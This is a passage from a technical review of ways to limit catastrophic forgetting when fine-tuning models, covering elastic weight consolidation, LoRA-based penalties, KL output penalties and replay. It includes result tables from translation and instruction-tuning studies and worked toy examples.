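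The same needs arise outside language. SevenNet is software for interatomic potentials, models that predict the forces between atoms in simulations of materials. Its reEWC option, which combines EWC with replay, comes from *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025). According to SevenNet's user guide, *Forgetting-prevented (Continual-learning) fine-tuning (reEWC)*, users must supply the importance estimates, as a file of Fisher values, and a matching file of the weights from before fine-tuning. If a weight has no Fisher value, SevenNet prints a warning and leaves it unconstrained.

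*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* suggests that developers who release a model should publish importance estimates with it, after a privacy review. These developers have the pre-training data, so they would not have to base the estimates on a substitute for it.

### Early uses

Machine translation was an early application of weight penalties. A system trained on general text can learn the vocabulary of a narrow field from a small collection of specialised text, but its general translations then get worse. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation* (Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2019) added EWC to the specialised training. This preserved most of the general quality that would otherwise have been lost, without lowering quality in the new field.

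In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, without old data. Their optimiser, RecAdam, gives every weight the same importance, so its penalty has the same form as L2-SP. The penalty dominates at the start of training and gradually gives way to the new-task loss. Their main aim was to raise scores on the new tasks, and they saw forgetting as an obstacle to that, so their results are better evidence about plasticity than about retention.

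Xiang and colleagues in 2023 and Šliogeris and colleagues in 2025 applied EWC to large language models. Both groups calculated the Fisher values once, before training, and kept them fixed. Zheng and colleagues, who cite both studies, consider this impractical for a long sequence of tasks, but it suits a developer who fine-tunes a model only once.

### Penalties on low-rank updates

LoRA greatly reduces the compute and memory the penalty needs because it trains only two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the frozen weights. In December 2025, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* introduced LaLoRA, which applies an EWC penalty to the entries of $A$ and $B$. LaLoRA first attaches the two matrices, with $A$ random and $B$ zero. It then runs a few batches of substitute data through the model and squares the gradient for each entry, which gives the batched form of the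 empirical Fisher. During fine-tuning, it penalises each entry for moving from its starting value, weighted by that entry's squared gradient.

The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, and trained 4.6 million LoRA entries. Estimating importance took less than a second per dataset. The penalty added 0.006 seconds and about 40 MB to each training step.

When $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ does not initially alter the output, so every entry of $A$ has a zero gradient and a Fisher value of zero, and only $B$ is penalised. For example, suppose a single weight $w = w_0 + ba$ has a Fisher value of 10, where $b$ starts at 0 and $a$ at 0.5. The Fisher value of $a$ is 0 and that of $b$ is $0.5^2 \times 10 = 2.5$. If training moves $b$ to 1 and $a$ to 2, then $w$ has moved by 2, and ordinary EWC with $\lambda=1$ would give a penalty of 20. Separate penalties on $a$ and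 $b$ total only 1.25.

The measurements in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* fit this account. About 2.75 million entries, the same number as in $A$, had an importance of exactly zero. These entries affect the output as soon as $B$ moves away from zero, although the paper describes them as flexible weights that can adapt freely. They changed by 0.025 on average with LaLoRA and 0.020 without a penalty. The most important tenth of the entries changed by 0.0001 with LaLoRA and 0.0145 without it. Larger changes in $A$ may therefore have partly made up for smaller ones in $B$.

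LaLoRA nonetheless reduced forgetting. The researchers made 15 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and measured retention on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science. They estimated importance from one batch of four examples from each of the same three datasets. The table gives averages over three runs:

| | Retention tests (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
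| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Uniform penalty, weaker | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Uniform penalty, stronger | 65.7 | 19.1 |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=10^3$ | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=10^5$ | 65.7 | 24.9 |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=10^6$ | 65.9 | 22.3 |

At 65.7% retention, LaLoRA scored almost 6 points more on mathematics than the uniform penalty, so the importance estimates seem to have helped. But using the same datasets to estimate importance and measure forgetting favours the method. The researchers partly addressed this by estimating importance on one dataset at a time. Using WinoGrande (pronoun questions) or ARC (science questions) alone reduced forgetting on all three datasets. All three are multiple-choice tests, so they give little information about abilities such as writing code.

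LaLoRA's advantage over a uniform penalty varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, LaLoRA reached 70.6% on the retention tests and 40.9% on mathematics, compared with 70.0% and 37.6% for a uniform penalty and 61.6% and 34.9% for plain LoRA. When the 3-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, one setting of the uniform penalty beat LaLoRA at $\lambda=10^3$ on both retention (65.7% to 64.9%) and MATH (7.6% to 7.0%). But every method scored below 10% on MATH, and repeated runs often differed by a point or more, so this test does not distinguish the methods well.

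EWC-LoRA, the method of Zheng and colleagues, penalises the product $BA$ instead of its two factors:

$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(BA)_{ij}^2$$

In the single-weight example, this gives the full penalty of 20. The product $BA$ is the change from the old weights, so the method needs no second copy of them. It needs a Fisher value for every entry of the original matrix, which for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 is 128 times as many values as LaLoRA stores. After each task, EWC-LoRA adds $BA$ to the main weights, starts a new pair of matrices and adds the new Fisher values to a running total, so its storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

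Zheng and colleagues compared ways of estimating weight importance, using a pre-trained image model that learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Their stability score is 100% minus the average relative drop from each task's best accuracy. Plasticity is the model's accuracy just after learning a task, relative to the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone.

| Importance estimate | Final accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plasticity (%) | Extra memory |
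|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 0 GB |
| Full matrix, once before training | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1 GB |
| $A$ and $B$ separately | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 4 GB |
| Full matrix, after each task | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 6 GB |

They suggest that the estimate made before training did poorly because it included directions belonging to the frozen weights. That is doubtful, since they prove in their appendix that the Fisher values for the full matrix and for the change to it are identical. The timing seems a more likely cause, because the estimate measured which weights mattered for the ten tasks before the model had learned any of them.

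On the other image datasets, the gain over plain LoRA ranged from 3.7 to 19.9 points. EWC-LoRA had the highest final accuracy on all four datasets except ImageNet-R, where it reached 72.9% and CL-LoRA, which adds modules for individual tasks, reached 78.7%. On sequences of four text-classification tasks, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1% with a Llama model of about a billion weights, compared with 60.3% for the better of two rival methods. This comparison did not include plain LoRA, so it does not show how much the penalty contributed.

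These results concern forgetting among the new tasks. EWC-LoRA has no penalty during the first task unless the developer supplies initial Fisher values, so nothing protects what the model learned in pre-training. Without those values, a developer who fine-tunes only once trains with no penalty at all.

### Fine-tuning for translation

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, tested directly how well fine-tuned models retain earlier abilities. They took Llama models that could already follow instructions and trained them on about a million sentences paired with their translations. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that compares each translation with its source and a human reference. They measured general ability as the average score on eight tests covering mathematics, code, reading comprehension, exam and science questions,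 truthfulness and instruction following.

They first compared eleven methods on Llama 3.2 1B, translating into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish. Four of the methods drew on general instruction data:

- mixing it into the training data;
- averaging the translation model's weights with those of a model trained on it;
- EWC;
- EWC-DR, the variant that reverses the logits when calculating importance.

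Another four methods used the probabilities a model assigns to the translation data. One was a KL penalty, which discourages changes in those probabilities, and the others ignored or gave less weight to certain words in the training translations. The remaining three methods were LoRA, freezing the bottom layers, and selective projection decay, which pulls weights back towards their original values only at certain steps.

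EWC had the best trade-off curve between translation quality and general ability for all three languages. For almost every setting of another method, some EWC setting scored higher on both COMET and the general average. A few runs of other methods beat the best EWC setting by a few tenths of a COMET point but lost several points of general ability. In Spanish, standard fine-tuning raised COMET from 81.3 to 86.2 and lowered the general average from 44.9 to 37.9. With EWC, the scores were 85.9 and 44.2.

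The original EWC also did better than EWC-DR. On Arabic and Spanish, models trained with the best EWC-DR settings kept at least as much general ability as those trained with the original, but translated less well. On Amharic, EWC-DR preserved no more general ability than standard fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues therefore left EWC-DR out of the next stage.

For that stage, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on half a million sentence pairs in each direction between English and Spanish, and ran the same experiment with Arabic. They estimated the Fisher values for EWC on 10,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. The main results for Spanish were:

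| | COMET | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Weight averaging | 87.0 | 61.5 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixing in all the general data | 86.9 | 60.0 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 87.0 | 54.3 |

EWC avoided most of the forgetting and improved translation about as much as standard fine-tuning did. In Arabic, standard fine-tuning lowered the general average from 66.8 to 58.5 and raised the COMET translation score from 84.4 to 86.7. EWC lowered the general average only to 66.1 and raised COMET to 86.6.

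Scholz and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped little because they applied it only to translation examples, where the model had to change. The penalty did not directly limit changes in the model's replies to other prompts. One of the word-ignoring methods skipped fewer than one word or word piece per batch, because it skips only those that the model finds improbable while being confident of something else.

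Scores on the individual tests in the general average changed by very different amounts. Under standard fine-tuning in Spanish, the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 61.5 to 36.4, and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 78.7 to 53.0. These two tests account for more than half of the total drop. The score on one of the code tests fell only from 85.3 to 82.1.

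DROP also affects the ranking of the methods. The DROP score was 27.1 under selective projection decay and 65.8 under LoRA, the latter above the original model's score. Without DROP, the average is 65.5 for EWC and 64.9 for selective projection decay, so the gap between them nearly disappears. EWC still keeps far more general ability than standard fine-tuning, which averages 58.6 on the same seven tests.

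For the 8-billion-weight comparison, Scholz and colleagues chose settings on the small model and adjusted them only slightly for the large one, so some methods may have done worse than they could have. Because they also changed the model's size, the data and the directions of translation all at once, they could not say why the larger model forgot more under standard fine-tuning despite having less to learn about translation.

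### Losing control over translations

Users often want to control how a model translates, for example by asking for formal Spanish, feminine word forms or a shorter subtitle. Scholz and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still followed such instructions. In one example, they asked for a formal translation of a question about someone's favourite film. The original model used the formal *usted*, but the models trained with standard fine-tuning and with EWC used informal forms.

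They tested three controls. For formality, they asked for formal and informal translations and counted how often the wording matched the request. For grammatical gender, they asked the model to use the opposite gender from the one in the source sentence. For length, they asked for shorter or longer translations and compared them with what the model wrote without that instruction. The Spanish results, in per cent, were:

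| | Formality | Gender | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 71.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Mixing in control examples | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 | 67.0 |

EWC kept almost none of the control that standard fine-tuning lost. It scored 55.5% on formality, barely above the 50% or so that a model would get by ignoring the instruction, since any translation would satisfy one of the two opposite requests. Its small lead on the overall average comes almost entirely from length, and even that gain is doubtful. When asked for longer translations, the EWC model complied more often than the standard one, but its COMET score fell to 74.3, against 83.7 for standard fine-tuning, so some of the extra length was evidently bad translation.

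LoRA, weight averaging and the KL penalty also scored close to standard fine-tuning, with averages between 32.1 and 36.8. In the Arabic experiment, which covered only gender and length, the average fell from 66.8 to 28.9 under standard fine-tuning and to 32.7 under EWC.

Estimating importance on examples of the controls did not help. Scholz and colleagues recalculated the Fisher values on 1,600 such examples, covering formality and gender, and trained the model again. The average for the controls was 34.8, and general ability fell to 58.1. However, the researchers kept $\lambda$ at 1,000, even though Fisher values from different data can differ greatly in size. If the control examples produced smaller values, the whole penalty would have been weaker, which could also explain the loss of general ability.

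Training on the same 1,600 examples plus 800 general ones raised the average for the controls to 67.0. The scores for formality and gender rose above the original model's. Length, which the examples did not cover, remained at 27.5%. When the examples covered gender but not formality, only gender improved.

Even this success depended on the wording of the prompts. The training examples had used the same instructions as the test, and when Scholz and colleagues reworded them only in the training examples, the average fell to 33.7, almost as low as under standard fine-tuning. The model had mostly learned to respond to particular phrases. The researchers leave open whether more varied prompts would teach it the general skill.

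### Why general ability survived and the controls did not

Scholz and colleagues begin their explanation by pointing out that, under any weight penalty, even an important weight will move if the change lowers the new-task loss enough. Suppose a weight starts at 0 with a Fisher value of 10, and the new-task loss is $\tfrac{k}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, where a larger $k$ means a stronger pull towards 1. With $\lambda=1$, the weight settles at $k/(k+10)$, which is 0.09 when $k=1$ and 0.91 when $k=100$. The penalty therefore preserves an ability only if moving the weights behind it would do little to lower the new-task loss.

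They argue that learning to translate did not require large changes to the weights used for general abilities such as mathematics and code. If it had, the EWC penalty should have harmed either translation or those abilities, but EWC matched the translation quality of standard fine-tuning while keeping the general average at 65.1. The results from the small model fit this reading. It had much more to learn in Amharic than in Spanish or Arabic, and the best EWC setting lost 2.5 points of general ability in Amharic, compared with less than a point in the other two languages.

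The controls, on the other hand, are part of translating. A request for a formal translation contains a sentence to translate, so the model probably processes it with many of the same weights as an ordinary translation request. Fine-tuning on a million ordinary translations repeatedly updates those weights, and in this account a fixed penalty is too weak to keep them close to their original values.

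A simpler explanation is that the Fisher values from general data missed the weights that the controls depend on. Scholz and colleagues checked for this by comparing how importance was distributed across the model's layers for general data and for control examples. The two distributions were nearly the same, with most of the importance in the first six layers and the last. That counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because two abilities can depend on different weights in the same layer.

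Scholz and colleagues did not measure how far individual weights moved, and present their explanation as a hypothesis. One test would be whether the weights that matter most for the controls move further under EWC than those that matter for general ability. Another would be to increase $\lambda$ on the 8-billion-weight model. If the hypothesis is right, a penalty strong enough to preserve the controls should also reduce the gain in translation quality.

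At each step, selective projection decay checks whether the update is moving a group of weights towards a region of higher loss, and pulls the group back towards its original values only if so. Although it uses neither old data nor Fisher values, it kept about half of the control over translation that standard fine-tuning lost in Spanish, and about a quarter in Arabic, so pulling weights back towards their starting values can preserve some control. Scholz and colleagues think that deciding at each step, rather than relying on a fixed estimate of importance, may explain the difference, but they did not test this separately.

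## Penalising changes in the model's outputs

An output penalty measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and leaves the weights free to change as long as the outputs stay the same. Weight penalties preserve a model's behaviour only indirectly, because a large change to some weights can leave the outputs almost the same, while many small changes can together alter them a great deal.

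### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to add classes to an image classifier without access to its original training data. Suppose the classifier recognises 1,000 kinds of object and has to learn 200 species of bird. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original network on every bird photograph and record the probabilities it gives to the 1,000 old classes.
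2. Add an output for each species, and train only the weights of these new outputs until they stop improving.
3. Train all the weights on two losses at once, one for naming the species and one for reproducing the recorded probabilities.

The recorded probabilities are soft targets, because they spread over several classes instead of marking one as correct. Li and Hoiem soften them further by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. With $T=2$, their setting, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the small ones count for more. With $y'$ for the softened targets and $\hat y'$ for the softened current outputs, the total loss is

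$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o \sum_i y'_i \log \hat y'_i$$

plus ordinary weight decay. The exact measure of difference mattered little, and three alternatives did almost as well.

Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on ImageNet (objects) or Places365 (scenes). The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost on the old task:

| Old task and new task | Standard fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Training on both datasets |
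|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then 20 everyday categories | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Objects, then bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Scenes, then bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects, then handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Learning without Forgetting scored within about a point of standard fine-tuning on the new tasks, and sometimes higher. But it prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting caused by training on digits. Training on both datasets caused almost no forgetting, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. Learning without Forgetting prevented so little because it matched the network's old outputs only on pictures of digits, which does little to preserve its responses to photographs.

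The fine-tuning baseline in these tests was fairly strong because it also began by training only the new outputs. Without that step, fine-tuning on birds cut accuracy on objects from 57.0% to 42.5%, whereas Learning without Forgetting cut it to 53.5%.

Li and Hoiem also tried a uniform weight penalty at several strengths, which gave a worse trade-off than the output penalty. They did not test EWC. When they added several tasks in turn, they recorded fresh targets from the latest network each time, and the method performed worse on the oldest task than joint training did.

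### The KL penalty in language models

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, penalise changes in these probabilities on the new-task data:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

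Here $p_{\theta^*}$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, but its value depends on which comes first. Suppose the original model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and fine-tuning changes this to 0.99 and 0.01. With the fine-tuned model first, as in the formula of Riemer and colleagues, the divergence is 0.64. With the original first, it is 1.61, and it would grow without limit as the second probability approached zero. If fine-tuning instead changed 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.5 each, the two values would swap. Putting the original first therefore penalises the model more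 for abandoning an answer that the original considered likely, while putting the fine-tuned model first penalises it more for favouring an answer that the original considered unlikely.

The penalty in Learning without Forgetting is also a KL penalty, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. It compares softened probabilities, with the original model's distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence.

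There is a less obvious difference between the two settings. Li and Hoiem gave the new classes their own outputs, so a network could in principle learn them without changing any old output. In a language model, the same probabilities serve every task, and the penalty competes directly with the new-task loss. For example, suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2. With the original first, the combined loss is lowest when the new probability is

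$$\frac{1+0.2\beta}{1+\beta}$$

This is an average of the training label (1) and the original probability (0.2), with weights of 1 and $\beta$. It comes to 0.99 for $\beta=0.01$, 0.93 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.6 for $\beta=1$.

Each training step needs an extra forward pass through the original model to calculate its probabilities on the same text. Riemer and colleagues put the total at 1.5 times the compute of standard fine-tuning, assuming that a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. If it takes twice as much, a common rule of thumb, the total is about 1.33 times. Recording the probabilities in advance, as Li and Hoiem did, is rarely practical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 1,000 examples of 512 tokens each would need about 150 GB of storage at two bytes per probability.

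Full fine-tuning also requires a second copy of the model in memory, because training overwrites the original weights. LoRA avoids this by keeping the original weights frozen, so the program can switch the addition $BA$ off for one pass and on for the next. For a 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, this saves 14 GB. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the extra pass also takes little compute with LoRA. That is doubtful, because the addition changes what later layers receive, so the two passes cannot share most of their computation.

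### The link to elastic weight consolidation

For small weight changes, the KL penalty is a version of EWC's penalty that keeps the whole Fisher matrix. Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta^*$ be the change in the weights, and expand the log-probability of each answer $y$ to second order:

$$\log p_{\theta^*+\Delta}(y) \approx \log p_{\theta^*}(y) + \Delta^\top g_y + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_y\,\Delta$$

where $g_y$ and $H_y$ hold the first and second derivatives. The divergence with the original first is the average of $\log p_{\theta^*}(y)-\log p_{\theta^*+\Delta}(y)$ over answers drawn from the original model. The average of $g_y$ is zero, because the probabilities must still sum to one and any rise has to come with a matching fall. The average of $-H_y$ is the Fisher matrix $F$. What remains is

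$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the same expression for the opposite order. The order therefore matters only when the outputs have changed substantially.

Riemer and colleagues use the expansion, without the factor of a half, to interpret the penalty as a Bayesian prior. The original model is the most probable one under this prior, which near the original weights is a Gaussian with precision proportional to $F$. EWC uses a similar Gaussian but keeps only the diagonal of $F$, so unlike the KL penalty, it penalises pairs of weight changes whose effects on the outputs cancel out.

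The KL penalty also remains accurate far from the original weights, because training recalculates it from the model's actual outputs at every step. In the earlier example of a confident two-answer model whose logit falls by 6, the quadratic formula gives a penalty of 0.18, while the true divergence, KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), is 1.55.

The disadvantage is that $F$ here is averaged only over the inputs on which training computes the divergence. A KL penalty on new-task inputs therefore measures only how the weights affect the model's answers to those inputs, and it can stay close to zero while other abilities deteriorate. EWC can instead compute $F$ on data that represent the old abilities.

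### Results on small instruction datasets

Riemer and colleagues tested the penalty on instruction-following Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. They trained each model with LoRA on five tasks separately: simplifying text, replying with empathy in a conversation, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each task had 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and they averaged every result over seven random seeds.

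The new-task gain is the increase in BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer. The models scored about 81 before training. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks, which cover commonsense, knowledge, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

Some runs also used replay. Because Qwen's training data are not public, Riemer and colleagues took passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and trained the model to predict their next tokens. The table gives averages over all four model sizes, in points:

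| Web passages per new example | $\beta$ | Forgetting | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The weakest KL penalty almost halved forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task. Raising $\beta$ to 0.01 removed most of the remaining forgetting but also lost more than a quarter of the gain, and at 0.1 the models barely learned the task. Replay alone cut forgetting by about two thirds and kept almost all of the gain. Combining replay of one web passage per example with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.001$ reduced forgetting to 2.8 points and kept the full gain. Replaying more passages helped little, and using seven per example multiplies the training compute by eight.

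Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had generated itself, but the text wasn't varied enough to make a meaningful difference. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports much better results with such text, so the generation method probably matters.

The small increase in the gain at $\beta=0.001$ may mean that the penalty discouraged the model from learning accidental features of the 1,000 examples. Riemer and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of information theory, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence for it. BERTScore gains and benchmark losses are also on different scales, so the 2.5 points of gain can't be compared directly with the 15.4 points of forgetting.

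A more serious limitation is that Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, chosen in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-weight model. A lower rate, like those Joshi and colleagues found, might have avoided some of the 15.4-point drop without any penalty, so the experiments do not show how much the penalty adds to a well-tuned baseline.

### Larger models forgot more

Without protection, forgetting rose steadily with size:

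| Model size (billions of weights) | General score before | Forgetting, no protection | Forgetting, $\beta=0.001$ | Forgetting, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48.1 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 58.4 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 66.2 | 17.1 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 68.3 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 2.0 |

After fine-tuning, the largest model scored 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's score before fine-tuning. The proportional loss rose with model size, from 19% to 31%, so the larger models' higher starting scores don't fully explain their greater losses. The share of weights trained doesn't explain the difference either, because LoRA's additions amounted to 0.46% of the smallest model and only 0.28% of the largest.

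*Forgetting in Language Models* found the opposite, that larger models forget less, but the two comparisons held different things constant. That paper compared models with the same pre-training loss and fine-tuned them to the same new-task loss, so a larger model had more spare capacity. Riemer and colleagues compared released models that differed in ability as well as size, and trained them all with the same settings. If larger models need a lower learning rate, a rate chosen for the 3-billion-weight model would have damaged the 14-billion-weight one more. Riemer and colleagues' result is a good reason to test large models for forgetting after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that size itself causes forgetting.

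### Whether new-task inputs can protect other abilities

The KL penalty of Riemer and colleagues relies on the assumption that a model whose outputs change little on the new task will also change little elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found strong evidence that the two changes are connected. They pre-trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the task perfectly.

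The KL divergence on digit images, with the original model as the first argument, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The opposite order explained 93%. The change in the weights, scaled by Fisher information from the old task, explained only 58%. In experiments with language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

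Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible divergence. Training on those labels caused the least forgetting of any method they tried. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately changed the divergence and forgetting fell with it. But they say they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

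The connection is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across several language models, training methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Sometimes a model with a larger divergence forgot less than one with a smaller divergence.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's inputs limits how much performance on that task can fall. A penalty on new inputs offers the same protection only if they are similar enough to the old ones. Li and Hoiem had left open what a penalty on a sample of different inputs could guarantee, and their digit experiment shows that the protection can be weak.

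To see why, consider a toy model with two weights, both starting at zero, whose output is $w_1+w_2$ for new inputs and $w_1$ for old inputs. The new task requires an output of 1, and squared differences stand in for the loss and the divergence. Standard fine-tuning changes both weights equally and ends at $w_1=w_2=0.5$, which moves the old output by 0.5. Adding an equally strong penalty on changes in the output for new inputs stops both weights at 0.25. The old output then moves half as far, but the model learns only half the task, which is no better than stopping early. Penalising changes in the output for old inputs would instead lead to $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, so the model would learn the whole task without changing its old output.

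Real tasks usually leave more freedom than this. When many output distributions would solve the task, as in the even-and-odd task, a penalty on new inputs can steer training towards one close to the original model's. That may be how Riemer and colleagues' weakest penalty reduced forgetting without reducing the gain.

The translation experiments of Scholz and colleagues are less encouraging. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a KL penalty on the translation data recovered 2.0 of the 11.0 points of general ability lost in Spanish, and 1.9 of 8.3 in Arabic. Without the DROP test, it recovered only 0.8 of 9.0 points in Spanish. Scholz and colleagues attribute the small recovery to applying the penalty only to translation inputs. That can't be the full explanation, because Riemer and colleagues also used only new-task inputs and prevented most of the forgetting.

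No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation of their disagreement is an inference. Penalty strength probably explains part of it. Scholz and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.05, which lies between two values that nearly eliminated forgetting for Riemer and colleagues. But equal coefficients may differ in strength, because a program may either average the divergence over tokens or sum it. The effect on learning is a better guide. The penalty in the translation runs left almost all of the improvement intact, whereas $\beta=0.1$ removed nearly three quarters of the gain for Riemer and colleagues. Their $\beta=0.001$ is a fairer comparison because it did not reduce performance on the new task. It prevented 43% of the forgetting on the 7-billion-weight model, whereas the penalty in the translation runs prevented 18% in Spanish and 23%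 in Arabic.

That only narrows the gap. A stronger penalty would probably have preserved more of the translation model's general ability but lowered its translation quality. Scholz and colleagues tried settings strong enough to lower translation quality on the 1-billion-weight model, and EWC still had the better trade-off curve. Riemer and colleagues did not compare their penalty with EWC, so their results do not contradict that ranking.

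Data size is another plausible reason. A thousand examples are easy to overfit, and much of the resulting change in the outputs may be useless to the new task, so a weak penalty can prevent it without hurting performance on that task. A million sentence pairs are harder to overfit and involve many more updates (about 15,600 per pass, compared with 125 for the smaller datasets), so more of the change in the outputs may be part of learning the task. The inputs differ too. Simplifying English articles or replying in an English conversation is arguably closer to the general benchmarks than translating sentences is. Finally, Scholz and colleagues applied the penalty while training all the weights, not with LoRA.

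The order of the two models in the divergence seems less likely to matter, because both orders give nearly the same value for small changes and predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment. Riemer and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first, while Scholz and colleagues do not specify the order.

A direct test would train on increasing amounts of data with the same penalty and measure the divergence on new-task inputs and general prompts. If the divergence grew only on the general prompts, the problem would be the choice of inputs used to compute the penalty. There is already some evidence that better-chosen inputs help. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model gradually lost the ability to follow two kinds of prompt that the method relied on but never trained it to follow, and its score collapsed to zero. KL penalties on the model's responses to those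 prompts prevented the collapse, although training for longer then brought no significant improvement. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting when computed on text resembling the pre-training data.

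## Replaying old data from an episodic memory

An episodic memory is a small store of examples that represent the old abilities. Replay mixes these examples into the new-task data, which supplies the old inputs that a KL penalty on new-task data lacks. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the average loss on examples from the memory and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. Many developers instead draw a share $p$ of the training examples from the memory. This minimises $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + pL_{\text{replay}}$, which is equivalent to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A share of 1% gives a weight of about 0.01, and a share of one half gives a weight of 1.

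The effect of the replay weight $\lambda$ depends on whether the tasks conflict. In the earlier two-weight model, the old loss is $(a-1)^2$, the new loss is $(a+b-3)^2$, and standard fine-tuning ends at $a=2$, $b=1$. With replay, the combined loss reaches zero only at $a=1$, $b=2$ for any $\lambda>0$, so $\lambda$ affects only how fast training gets there. At a learning rate of 0.1, after a fast initial phase, the remaining error halves about every 9 steps with $\lambda=1$ and about every 700 steps with $\lambda=0.01$. If instead a single weight $\theta$ has an old loss of $\theta^2$ and a new loss of $(\theta-1)^2$, the tasks conflict, and the combined loss is lowest at $\theta=1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weight ends at 0.99, and the old ability is almost as badly damaged as without replay. A tiny share of old data can therefore be enough only if the network can fit both tasks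 at once.

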